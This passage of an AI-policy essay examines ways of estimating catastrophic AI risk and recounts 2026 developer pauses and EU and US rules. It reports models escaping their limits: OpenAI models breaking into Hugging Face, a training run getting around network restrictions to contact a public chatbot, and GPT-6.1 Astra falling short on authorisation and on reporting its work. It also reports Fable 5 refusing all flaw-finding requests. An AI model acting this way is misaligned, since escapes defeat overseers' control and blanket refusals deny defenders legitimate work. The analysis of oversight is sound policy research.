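The ratings also have to support decisions, as in February, when Anthropic concluded from its four ratings that its continued development of AI passed a "societal cost-benefit test". In the invented release decision, the break-even probabilities for a possible loss of 1,000 were about 0.011 percent and 0.9 percent. If "low" can mean anything from 1 in 20,000 (0.005 percent) to 1 in 50 (2 percent), it could justify releasing the model without safeguards, releasing it with them or holding it back.

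## Attempts to estimate the probabilities

Anthropic multiplied rough guesses to estimate the risk from novel weapons at between 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 50 per decade. Other researchers have tried to produce such figures more carefully by questioning experts under set rules, assembling panels of forecasters, breaking an attack into steps, or writing disaster scenarios for insurance specialists to price. All of these methods still depend on judgement, but they differ in how easily someone could discover that the judgement was wrong.

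### Questioning experts

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) used a version of the Delphi method to estimate how much AI helps cybercriminals. In the Delphi method, experts answer privately, read one another's reasons and answer again. This reduces the influence that the most confident person can have in an open discussion.

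The researchers asked each expert questions such as how likely a ransomware gang is to complete one step of an attack if its AI model can solve a particular test problem. The expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, a level of confidence that the truth lay between those two values, and reasons for the answer. Superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events, then led an online discussion, after which everyone answered again in private. The researchers turned each expert's range for each question into a probability distribution. A computer then repeatedly picked one expert at random and drew a value for every question from that expert's distributions.

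Collecting estimates from experts is slow. A single attack scenario required 50 estimates from each expert in each round. Nine of the 43 experts the team approached agreed to take part, so it could question experts about only one of its nine scenarios.

The answers were also uneven. One expert's estimate of a quantity for attackers with AI was a third of the figure the team had supplied for attackers without it, apparently because the expert had overlooked that figure. Experts whose guesses were far from the group's average ought to have given wider ranges, since their colleagues' disagreement was a reason for doubt. The correlation between distance from the average and width of range was as high as 0.8 for some experts, but for one it was 0.08, which is almost no relationship.

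### A forecasting panel on epidemics

*Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in 2025, describes the largest study of expert opinion on AI and biological weapons. The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters to estimate the chance that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028, and how that chance would change if AI had certain abilities.

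| Assumption | Median expert's estimate for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

The safeguards were protection against jailbreaks, a requirement that developers keep the weights of leading models private, and a legal requirement that synthetic DNA sellers screen their customers and orders. The experts expected these measures together to remove about 90% of the added risk.

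Most participants thought AI would not match the virologists until after 2030. The institute and SecureBio then tested OpenAI's o3 and found that it already matched them.

Anyone can check the two medians against each other. A person's overall estimate should be an average of the estimates with and without the capability, weighted by how likely the capability is. If *c* is the chance that AI reaches the virologists' level by early 2026, the date the question assumed, and *x* is the risk if it does not, then

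0.3% = *c* × 1.5% + (1 − *c*) × *x*

Since *x* cannot be negative, *c* can be at most 20 percent. Someone who held both median views and then learned about o3 would have to raise the overall estimate fivefold, to 1.5 percent, or admit that the test meant less than they had thought. (The medians may come from different people, so perhaps nobody held exactly this pair.)

The institute later asked 77 people a similar question, widening the event to include $1 trillion in damage. Although o3 had passed the test long before then, the median estimate was still 0.3 percent. That is hard to reconcile with the first panel's 1.5 percent, though the panels had different members, which may explain some of the gap.

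Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, compare the second panel's forecasts with the results of the trial with 153 novices. The median forecast was that 12 percent of the internet-only group and 27 percent of the group with AI would complete the three core tasks. The actual figures were 6.6 and 5.2 percent. Virologists were furthest off, at 30 and 40 percent, and superforecasters were closest, at 8 and 16 percent, but these groups of forecasters were small enough that the differences between them could be due to chance.

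The first panel underestimated what AI knew about virology, and the second overestimated how much that knowledge would help a beginner in a laboratory. Raising or lowering the final estimate can't correct both errors, because they concern different steps on the way to an epidemic.

After learning the trial's result, 26 members of the second panel lowered their estimates of epidemic risk, 30 kept theirs and nine raised theirs. The median fell to 0.2 percent, and the estimates moved closer together. The members had also seen one another's forecasts, so some of that agreement may be conformity.

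### Multiplying the steps of an attack

For each of their nine scenarios, which range from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states, Murray and colleagues calculated

expected yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × P(an attempt succeeds) × damage per success

They took the steps of each attack from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of hackers' tactics, and multiplied together the probability of each step given the one before. They estimated the figures without AI mostly from records that predate criminals' widespread use of it. To account for AI, they asked how each figure would change if attackers had models that could solve progressively harder problems from two hacking benchmarks.

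Expected harm rose in seven of the nine scenarios with the best models of October 2025, and it generally rose further under the assumption that AI could solve every problem in both benchmarks. No single factor explained the increase across the scenarios, so AI seemed to make attacks both more numerous and more effective. Models have improved since then, so these estimates probably understate what attackers can now do.

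For eight scenarios, the team used Claude Sonnet 4.5 instead of a panel of human experts and told it to answer as five different cybersecurity specialists. One human expert checked its answers for implausible values. In the scenario that people had also estimated, Claude's probabilities were within 6 percent of theirs on average, but its estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70 percent lower. The human experts also predicted a far larger increase in total harm from AI than Claude did, in some cases over ten times as large.

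AI seemed to reduce harm in only two scenarios, espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. Claude's rationale was that current AI tools might mislead skilled attackers, but its estimates also had narrower ranges than the figures without AI, which cut off the high values and lowered the average. This flaw in the method is one reason Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions.

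The models also leave out new defences and assume that attackers can get past every safeguard. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) adds that cyberattacks can spread between connected systems, which a model of one attack on one target will miss.

### How errors multiply

Multiplying uncertain probabilities can compound their errors. In a hypothetical attack with five steps, each step has a 10 percent chance of success if the previous one succeeded. The central estimate for the whole attack is 1 in 100,000, but each step's probability could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction.

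If every figure is too low by the full factor of three, the true probability is 3⁵ = 243 times the estimate. If every figure is too high, it is 243 times smaller. But errors that have nothing to do with one another will usually cancel in part. On a logarithmic scale the errors add, and the spread of a sum of five independent errors grows with the square root of five, so the whole attack is uncertain by a factor of 3^√5, or about 12. (This treats each range as, say, a 90 percent interval on a bell curve, and gives a 90 percent interval for the product.)

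| Errors in the five steps | Uncertainty either way | Range for the whole attack |
|---|---|---|
| All as large as possible, in the same direction | 243 times | 1 in 24 million to 1 in 410 |
| Correlation of 0.5 | 70 times | 1 in 7 million to 1 in 1,400 |
| Independent | 12 times | 1 in 1.2 million to 1 in 8,600 |

Real errors are probably correlated, because someone who underrates an AI model is likely to underrate it at every step. Murray and colleagues therefore had their computer draw all its values from one expert at a time, to preserve each person's tendency to guess high or low. This method cannot correct a mistake that nearly all the experts share, such as the first epidemic panel's mistake about virology.

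The average of the possible values is also higher than the central estimate, since tripling a probability adds more than dividing it by three takes away. With independent errors, the average here is about 1 in 33,000, three times the central figure. Bates argues in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* that averages mislead when the steps are this uncertain, and prefers to show the whole distribution. That gives readers a better picture, but a developer comparing expected payoffs, as in break-even analysis, needs the average because using the central estimate would understate the danger by a factor of three.

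### Pricing imaginary disasters

A model of attack steps can include only attacks that someone has thought of. Carpenter and colleagues propose a method called dark speculation for adding more. An agency, which could be a government body, a nonprofit or an insurer, writes a detailed story of a catastrophe. Underwriters, who assess risks for insurers, estimate how likely the catastrophe is and how much it would cost, and also track real incidents. The agency combines their figures into a revised estimate of total risk, publishes it with the story, and then starts on a new one.

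In their mathematical model, each kind of catastrophe *k* has a frequency λ*ₖ* and an average loss ξ*ₖ*, and the expected yearly loss is the sum of λ*ₖ* × ξ*ₖ*. An analyst who does not take part in the process might still think of catastrophe *k*, with probability π*ₖ*. On average that analyst underestimates the yearly loss by

Σ (1 − π*ₖ*) × λ*ₖ* × ξ*ₖ*

Suppose the underwriters expect a particular disaster once in 1,000 years and expect it to cost $50 billion, an average of $50 million a year. If the analyst had a 20 percent chance of thinking of it, the analyst's estimate would be too low by an average of $40 million a year. The formula takes the underwriters' figures as correct, so it measures what the analyst leaves out and is not evidence that those figures are accurate.

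Carpenter and colleagues consider it most important to keep the writers and the underwriters separate. They derive a condition under which the process still improves the estimate when a writer exaggerates. The underwriters' correction has to outweigh what the exaggeration would add to the average over all the rounds so far. For example, if a story's loss grows tenfold and the underwriters leave its frequency unchanged, its expected loss also grows tenfold. To bring the expected loss below where it started, they have to cut the frequency by more than a factor of ten.

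This supports using sceptical underwriters, but the model assumes that the two groups are independent and does not prove that separating them makes the underwriters sceptical. The paper also considers a case in which the underwriters are as alarmed as the writer. The process can then push the estimate high enough for a regulator to prohibit a technology that an analyst who had never heard the story would have allowed. Even good scepticism helps only if the story is exaggerated.

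The precedent for this approach, the American exercise with the car bomb in Atlanta, mainly has insurers estimate how much they would lose rather than how likely the attack is, so it gives them little practice at estimating probability, the harder half of the task. Carpenter and colleagues also concede that disasters may come in clusters, though their model treats them as independent, and that writers may favour dramatic or familiar events. Publishing the stories could teach attackers, and a misaligned AI system might choose an action that nobody had written about.

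### The argument that the numbers are too unreliable

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) make the best-known criticism of such estimates in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They focus on the probability that AI will cause human extinction, and consider three ways a forecaster could justify an estimate to a sceptic.

One way to estimate a probability is to count similar past events, known as a reference class, as a car insurer does. Forecasters have proposed comparing extinction from AI with the extinction of animal species, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these helps predict whether people will build a superintelligent system or lose control of it.

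A forecaster with no reference class could still reason from a tested theory. Astronomers can do this for asteroids, because they have seen thousands of small impacts, know how frequency falls as size rises, and can calculate how large an impact would cause a global catastrophe. Forecasters have no comparable theory for AI, because the unknowns are how the technology will progress and how people will govern it.

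The remaining method is personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". In a months-long tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, the median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent. The experts' upper-quartile estimate was at least 100 times the superforecasters' lower-quartile estimate. Participants had a financial incentive to persuade one another, but few changed their minds.

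A good track record would not show which forecasters to believe. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, while the other never reports less than 1 percent, even for a one-in-a-million risk. Under one common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95 percent sure that the first forecaster had the better score, and under another about a trillion. Underestimating a rare event that then happens can ruin a forecaster's score, so forecasters who are unsure have a reason to guess high.

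They think a government should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of a figure that reasonable people can reject, but they don't object to academics making such forecasts or companies using them.

The argument applies less strongly to the other estimates in this section. Cyberattacks happen every day, so Murray and colleagues had some data on attacks without AI, though their models still rely on judgement for the effect of AI. Narayanan and Kapoor also approve of forecasts of milestones such as benchmark scores, because people can soon check them. The epidemic panels are evidence for this, since the institute found the error about virology within months.

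In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. They take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research, but they expect people and organisations to adapt more slowly than the technology improves, and the speed of that adaptation to determine how quickly AI has its effects. They recommend reforming institutions and making society more resilient. This is consistent with the 2024 essay, which favoured policies that would help whether the risk turned out to be large or negligible.

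### Replies

Hickman (2024), who worked for the forecasting platform Metaculus, replied to the essay within weeks in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, arguing that probabilities for rare or unique events are useful and can inform policy. When people state their beliefs as probabilities, others can track who predicts AI progress well, and governments can use the figures alongside scenario planning.

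Another reply is the Bayesian argument that every decision implies a probability, including a government's decision not to restrict AI. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, and a reader commented on the essay that this was also a claim about a probability nobody can estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor answer the Bayesian argument by putting the burden of evidence on those who want to restrict people's freedom. Critics who care more about irreversible harm would put it on the developer.

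The most practical reply is that others can criticise a stated number, as Mowshowitz did with Anthropic's figures for novel weapons. Murray and colleagues published their figures partly for this reason. The 2022 tournament suggests that exchanging numbers and arguments may not be enough to change minds. The later epidemic panel's estimates did move closer together, but its members had also seen the result of an experiment.

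In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) accepts that experts' guesses may be the best evidence available, but points out that policymakers don't have to ask for them as probabilities.

### What the estimates can be used for

None of these figures is reliable enough to show whether a model stays within a fixed risk limit. In the earlier worked example, based on the method of Koessler and colleagues, the limit was an added risk of 1 in 10,000 a year. The middle half of the second epidemic panel's estimates of the total risk of an epidemic ranged from 0.005 percent to 1 percent, or from half that limit to 100 times it.

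Comparisons are more reliable because some errors cancel. A forecaster whose estimates of epidemic risk are all ten times too high could still be right that safeguards remove most of the increase. Murray and colleagues recommend their results for comparisons such as deciding which defences to build first. But errors cancel only if they affect both sides equally, and Claude's narrow ranges distorted some scenarios more than others. A company that ranked threats by those results would have placed espionage too low.

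A model of attack steps can also help researchers decide what to study next. Suppose one of the five steps in the invented attack is uncertain by a factor of ten and the others still by a factor of three, with independent errors. The probability of the whole attack is then uncertain by a factor of about 24. Finding the exact probability of the most uncertain step would reduce that to 9, while doing the same for any other step would reduce it only to about 20. In practice, the best step to study may be less clear. Murray and colleagues found that all four factors in their own models contributed about equally to the uncertainty.

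People can also use numerical estimates to check whether a set of beliefs is consistent, as with the 20 percent ceiling in the first epidemic panel. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) converted forecasts about engineered pathogens that kill more than 1 percent of the world's population into yearly rates. Biosecurity experts had put the chance of such a pandemic at 1.22 percent by 2030 and 8 percent by 2050, which implies that the yearly risk nearly doubles after 2030, from 0.18 to 0.35 percent. Only 14 experts gave these forecasts, and their figures may be far too high. But anyone who repeats them now has to explain why the yearly risk would nearly double, and evidence about technology and safeguards can help answer that question.

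## Holding a model back without a risk estimate

In 2026, developers sometimes went beyond adding safeguards and held models back without publishing a risk estimate. They could do this in four ways, none of which stops a competitor from releasing its own model.

| Response | What the developer does | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Staged access | Gives the model to chosen users first, then to more | An approved user misuses it, a thief copies it, or it does damage inside the company |
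| Refusing release | Keeps the model from all outside users | Theft, or damage inside the company |
| Slowing development | Postpones or stretches out the training of new models | Anything its existing models can do |
| Stopping | Halts training, and sometimes use, until it has met some condition | Anything its released models can do |

### Claude Mythos

Early in the training of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic saw signs that the model would be unusually capable. It reviewed the model's behaviour for 24 hours before letting staff use it widely from 24 February 2026, the first time it had done such a review. In tests the model found previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and worked out how to exploit them without human help. In April Anthropic announced the model but gave it only to about 50 organisations, which were to use it to find and fix flaws in important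 software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation among them.

Anthropic held the model back even though it rated all the catastrophic risks it tracked as low or very low. It had evidence of an ability but no estimate of how many people would misuse it. It said the decision did not stem from its Responsible Scaling Policy, and GovAI pointed out that the February rewrite had removed the policy's references to hacking. One reading in the online discussion *Anthropic is really pushing the frontier* is that the policy had failed to control the release. Another is that Anthropic was responding to a specific threat and not to the general dangers the policy covers.

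On 2 June Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations. The first partners had by then found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and checking, reporting and fixing them had become slower than finding them. Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that a general release would need safeguards that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had built. A week later it released Claude Fable 5, a public model of the same class.

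Anthropic probably settled for a cruder safeguard than it wanted. When a user asks Fable 5 to find software flaws, it refuses and a weaker model answers instead, according to CNA's *Anthropic rolls out public version of Mythos without cybersecurity capability*. This blocks students and defenders along with attackers. Organisations already in the programme could move to Mythos 5, which did not have these restrictions.

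Three days after the release, the American government ordered Anthropic to cut off access for all foreign nationals, and the company had to switch both models off for everyone. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The company later made both models available again.

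### OpenAI's pauses and GPT-6.1 Astra

After its models broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet, then let them resume case by case. In August it reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold while smaller runs provided evidence about how the models behaved. Expanded monitoring added roughly 20 percent to the computing cost of running the models it covered.

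OpenAI also wrote that staff should pause the activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that an alert about a critical security breach was false. On 20 September a model in training got around its network restrictions, reached a public chatbot and sent it 18 requests for help with its task. The automatic shut-off did not work, and staff stopped the run two and a half hours after the alert, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*.

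OpenAI then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Its safety case, a structured argument that the run was safe, had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet. The pause lasted 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. Days after the incident, OpenAI proposed requiring a safety case before any frontier run of this kind continues, but conceded in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that these would be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

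In the same month, OpenAI decided not to release a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and on how it reported its work to users. Jain described a trade-off between a lazy model that stops at every obstacle and a persistent one that may do things the user never allowed. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models. Jain gave no figure for the bar, so outsiders cannot tell how far below it the model fell.

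By November OpenAI had turned these responses into a procedure, which it described in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). A model trains in isolated environments, then employees use it, and then the public does, with a safety review before each new stage. During training the company relies mostly on isolation and monitoring, because it cannot yet count on the model's good behaviour. Staff can now cut off a research run's output within 35 seconds. The reviews are internal, and OpenAI says only that its Safety Advisory Group and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board "may" examine the decisions.

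### Anthropic's six-week delay

At the end of November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay the first stage of training new frontier models, called pretraining, by six weeks. The arrangement runs until January, and he will extend it if he is not satisfied with progress by then, according to Tahiti Infos. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic had already moved dozens of employees to security, safeguards and alignment, and planned to move more than 100 others.

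Deciding whether to release a model requires an estimate of the risk, but deciding on a short delay requires only a rough estimate of how much the extra work would reduce that risk. Suppose the invented model's benefit of 1 arrives evenly over a year and the harm from a disaster is still 100. A six-week delay gives up about 0.12 of benefit, so it is worthwhile if the work done in that time lowers the probability of disaster by more than about 0.12 percentage points, whether from 5 percent to 4.88 or from 0.5 percent to 0.38. Amodei's condition for ending the delay is that the company is satisfied with its progress, which only the company can judge.

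### Observed behaviour as a trigger

In 2019 OpenAI held back its language model GPT-2 because it did not know what would happen once people could generate text on demand. Mowshowitz's *Claude Mythos* calls that concern reasonable at the time, although GPT-2 proved harmless. In the other cases, the developers were reacting to something a model had done. The danger from Mythos was already evident because the model had found the flaws.

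An observed failure can justify a halt even when nobody can estimate the risk. Suppose a disaster in training requires two independent events: the model reaches the internet, with probability *a*, and the monitors miss it, with probability *b*. The chance of disaster is then *a* × *b*. Once the model has shown that it can reach the internet, the chance is *b* until someone blocks its access. If the company had estimated *a* at 1 percent, the risk is now a hundred times what it had accepted, whatever *b* is.

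The trigger depends on monitoring, so a company that monitors its models poorly will find fewer reasons to pause. It also works only for dangers that first appear in a mild form. Models exceed their authorisation often enough for developers to see it happen, but the first clear sign that a model can help someone make a biological weapon may be an attack.

The companies also did not say beforehand which behaviour would lead to which response. Anthropic's models had entered outside systems during tests too, and Anthropic responded by raising a risk rating from "very low" to "low", while OpenAI stopped training after its incidents. Observed failures are therefore a sound reason to stop, and a better one than a disputed estimate, but a period without failures is weak grounds for resuming. OpenAI's condition for resuming in September was stronger, since the company had to confirm that the gap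 was closed and attack the system again.

### The end of Anthropic's promise to pause

No promise required Anthropic to hold back Mythos or delay pretraining, because it had dropped its promise to pause in February 2026. It could not tell whether its models had passed its thresholds, and governments had been slow to regulate, although GovAI notes that frameworks like Anthropic's had become a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. One company also could not build the strongest safeguards alone, such as protection of a model's weights against the most capable state hackers. The promise also gave Anthropic a reason not to declare a threshold met, because doing so could bring expensive safeguards or a pause.

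The promise had always allowed exceptions, though many people took it as binding and Anthropic did not correct them. GovAI points to a footnote in the first policy that let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless competitor was close to causing a global catastrophe. The second version broadened this exception to cover any developer about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

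In its place, Anthropic introduced the risk reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals that it describes as "no hard commitments". It promised to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards if they are more effective and cost about the same. If the company justifies going ahead partly by how little it adds to existing risk, its board and the trust that helps oversee it must approve the risk report.

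Critics can fairly say that Anthropic gave up precaution where it demands the most. It still promises unconditionally to keep its ASL-3 protections for biology, which were already in place, but protection against state hackers became a recommendation to the whole industry. GovAI thought that dropping the promise to pause made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. A pause would have shown the world that a leading developer considered the danger serious, and Anthropic would not have the same effect by reporting an unacceptable risk and then justifying the release.

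GovAI had never expected Anthropic to pause, so it was less worried than it might have been. It thought Anthropic could keep its promise and fall behind, keep it and use the exception, or drop it and explain why. The second option would have rewarded Anthropic for arguing that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. GovAI preferred the third for its honesty. Its view was negative at first but became more positive, though it noted that Anthropic would still largely be assessing its own work. It also feared that other companies would copy the weaker promises without the new reports.

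Anthropic replied that a promise to stop unilaterally would have taken away its "ability to do safety research and advance the public benefit". Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, said that sufficient regulation did not look likely. GovAI answered that if only regulation could solve the problem, Anthropic should campaign harder for it. Two months after the rewrite, Anthropic wrote in the Mythos system card that it was "alarming" that the world was on track for superhuman systems without stronger safety mechanisms across the industry, but it continued developing its models.

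### Whether one company's pause lowers the total risk

Anthropic's assumption that its rivals would carry on if it paused is only partly true. At a staff meeting in September, Sam Altman discussed a voluntary pause by OpenAI and other developers. Siddiqui (2026) noted in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that agreement might be difficult. OpenAI slowed its training without an agreement, and Anthropic did the same three months later. Amodei concedes that being ahead "accelerates the field", so a leader's pause may also slow the companies chasing it.

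The argument also assumes that rivals would soon have equally dangerous models, and the evidence for this is better. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to match Mythos within 6 to 12 months, and by 7 August OpenAI had determined that Astra might have reached OpenAI's Critical level for hacking. But four months is long enough to be useful. Attackers can no longer exploit the flaws that Anthropic's partners fixed in that time, whichever model they use, so staged access can lower the total risk even if rivals catch up.

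How much a pause achieves depends on the kind of danger. With misuse, each developer's marginal risk can be small even though the absolute risk is large. Suppose the yearly chance of a catastrophic cyberattack is 1 in 10,000 without capable models, rises to 9 in 10,000 once any developer sells one, and rises by another 0.5 in 10,000 for each further developer. With five developers, the chance is 11 in 10,000. Each model adds only 0.5 in 10,000 given the other four, because attackers will use another model if one developer pauses, but the five together add 10 in 10,000. If every developer releases any model with a marginal risk below 1 in 10,000, all five models are released.

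Suppose instead that the danger is a developer's own model escaping its control, and that each developer adds a risk of 2 in 10,000 whatever the others do. The total added risk is still 10 in 10,000, but one company's pause removes 2 of those 10 instead of 0.5. If OpenAI had not been running the models that broke into Hugging Face, a competitor's model would not have broken in instead. The argument about rivals is much weaker for unauthorised behaviour than for misuse, and it does not excuse a company whose own models are hard to control.

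The last assumption is that a company that pauses would lose its influence over safety. That may be true of an indefinite halt, but a leading company could probably pause for six weeks without losing its influence. Anthropic's argument against stopping alone for years does not apply to short pauses tied to specific work.

### The pacing proposals

Amodei now proposes slowing all AI developers at once. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in the autumn, he called for companies to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, for democratic governments and industry to jointly govern the pace of AI, and for the United States to seek coordination with China while keeping its export controls. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined legislation that would require developers to assess their models' risks, submit to tests and audits, and admit outside evaluators with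 this access. The legislation would also set speed limits meant to keep AI development from becoming fully self-improving, and regulate how fast companies build the most advanced models.

Amodei still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, he expects great benefits from it, and he believes developers can build it safely. If Anthropic came to believe otherwise, he writes, it would stop. Mowshowitz replies that Amodei doesn't explain why he thinks developers can build it safely or how he would find out he was wrong. The worry about authoritarian states is also an argument only against a pause that excludes them, and Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether he would favour one that included everybody.

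OpenAI has already fallen short on the first step, the "employee-like access" that Altman promised evaluators in September. In November it let in staff from four outside organisations, but Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for such access exist yet and that it expects to widen it. Mowshowitz thinks that Anthropic's evaluators don't have full employee-like access either, because both companies have trade secrets to protect.

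OpenAI made its own proposal on 30 November, within hours of Amodei's. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, argued for limits on how far AI should exceed human abilities. Companies would have to show that their safeguards were adequate each time a model was about to pass a shared capability limit, so nobody would first have to estimate the probability of a catastrophe. If every developer followed the same rule, none could excuse a release by pointing to a less careful rival.

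But the rule would need a capability measure that works across companies. OpenAI suggests combining other evaluations with perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next words of a text. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI has published scores for its own models, but it calculated them with internal code, and outsiders cannot check them. It has also not said who would enforce the limits.

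## What laws and regulators require

Some laws already bind the leading developers, although none sets a maximum probability of catastrophe. The European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on these developers since August 2025. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) has applied since January 2026, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect in January 2027. Britain tests models but relies on developers to submit them voluntarily.

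| | European Union | California and New York | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers the duty | Training that took more than 10²⁵ operations | Training that took more than 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only for companies with revenue above $500 million | Nothing; developers agree to testing |
| What evidence the developer needs | An estimate of probability and severity, backed by its own and outside tests | Whatever its own published framework calls for | None |
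| Who has to prove what | The developer has to justify its view that the risk is acceptable | The state has to show that the developer broke its framework, misled the public or failed to report | Nobody has to prove anything |
| What happens if the evidence is unclear | The developer has to allow a safety margin, and holds back if it still can't call the risk acceptable | Whatever its framework provides for | Ministers and developers decide for themselves |

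### The compute presumption

The AI Act's strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", which it ties to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Nobody can measure those capabilities before a model exists, so the Act presumes them in any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer has to notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, and may then argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold as having systemic risk.

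The threshold of 10²⁵ operations assigns the burden of proof when the probability of a dangerous capability is unknown. If neither side has good evidence about what a model can do, the duties apply above the threshold and not below it. A developer above the threshold cannot avoid them by pointing to inconclusive tests.

The presumption can miss models improved after training, because improvements such as those Davidson and colleagues reviewed add little to a model's training compute. An improvement equivalent to five times the original compute could make a model trained with 3 × 10²⁴ operations perform like one trained with 1.5 × 10²⁵ without triggering the presumption. The Commission would have to notice the model and designate it.

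### The EU Code of Practice

The Act requires developers of these models to assess and reduce systemic risks but does not specify how. The Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), drafted by independent experts, sets out a method. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must show in some other way that it complies with the Act. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories.

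Signatories to the Code must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. OpenAI could drop persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, but it must still assess manipulation under the Code.

For each risk, the developer must estimate the probability and severity of harm using at least state-of-the-art methods. It may express the estimate as a probability distribution, a range of percentages or a word. One example in the Code is a matrix with the entries "probability: unlikely" and "impact: high". A developer can therefore meet this requirement without giving a number, and the Code has no scale that defines "unlikely".

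The developer then defines risk tiers, which work like capability thresholds. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier the model has not reached. The developer also forecasts when one of its models will pass the highest tier they have reached so far. Finally, it must justify its claim that using these tiers keeps the risk acceptable. Stelling and colleagues found this justification missing from every company's framework. But the developer chooses the tiers and decides what "acceptable" means, so two companies could accept very different amounts of risk and both follow the Code.

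The Code deals with uncertainty mainly through a safety margin. When developers compare a model with their criteria, the margin must allow for later improvements to the model, weak elicitation, the past accuracy of similar assessments, and people getting around safeguards. Suppose a developer's tier begins where a model raises novices' success in the laboratory to 15 percent, as in the earlier worked example, and outsiders' best results with its previous models were about 1.5 times what the developer's own tests had found. The developer should then treat any result above 10 percent in its own tests as reaching the tier.

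A developer can set a margin like this from a record of past errors, without knowing the probability of an attack. A developer that has no such record has to guess how large the margin should be, and the Code requires only that it be "appropriate".

Signatories may continue developing, selling or using a model only if they have determined that its risks are acceptable. If they have not, or if they foresee the risks soon becoming unacceptable, they must withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards and assess it again. An inconclusive assessment therefore counts against release. But developers make this judgement themselves, and the Commission's AI Office usually receives their reasons only when the model goes on sale. Unlike a medicines regulator, the Office does not approve products in advance.

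The Code also includes the precautionary principle in a recital, an introductory clause that guides interpretation of the rest. The recital gives the principle an important role where "the lack or quality of scientific data does not yet permit a complete assessment". Its only stated consequence is that developers should take current trends in research and adoption into account when they identify risks. This may lead them to list a danger before anyone has seen it, but the recital contains no instruction to hold back a model whose risks they cannot assess. That decision falls under the Code's acceptance criteria and safety margin.

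A developer can skip outside testing for a given risk if the model is no more capable than a "safe reference model" and shows no other sign of greater risk. Any model that was on the market before the Code appeared in July 2025 can serve as the reference without having gone through the Code's assessment, provided that the developer knows it well and there are no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. This reverses the burden of proof, because an older model can be treated as safe unless there is reason to think otherwise. Claude Opus 4 was already on the market when the Code appeared, and Anthropic had been unable to rule out that it could help with weapons.

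### The AI Office since August 2026

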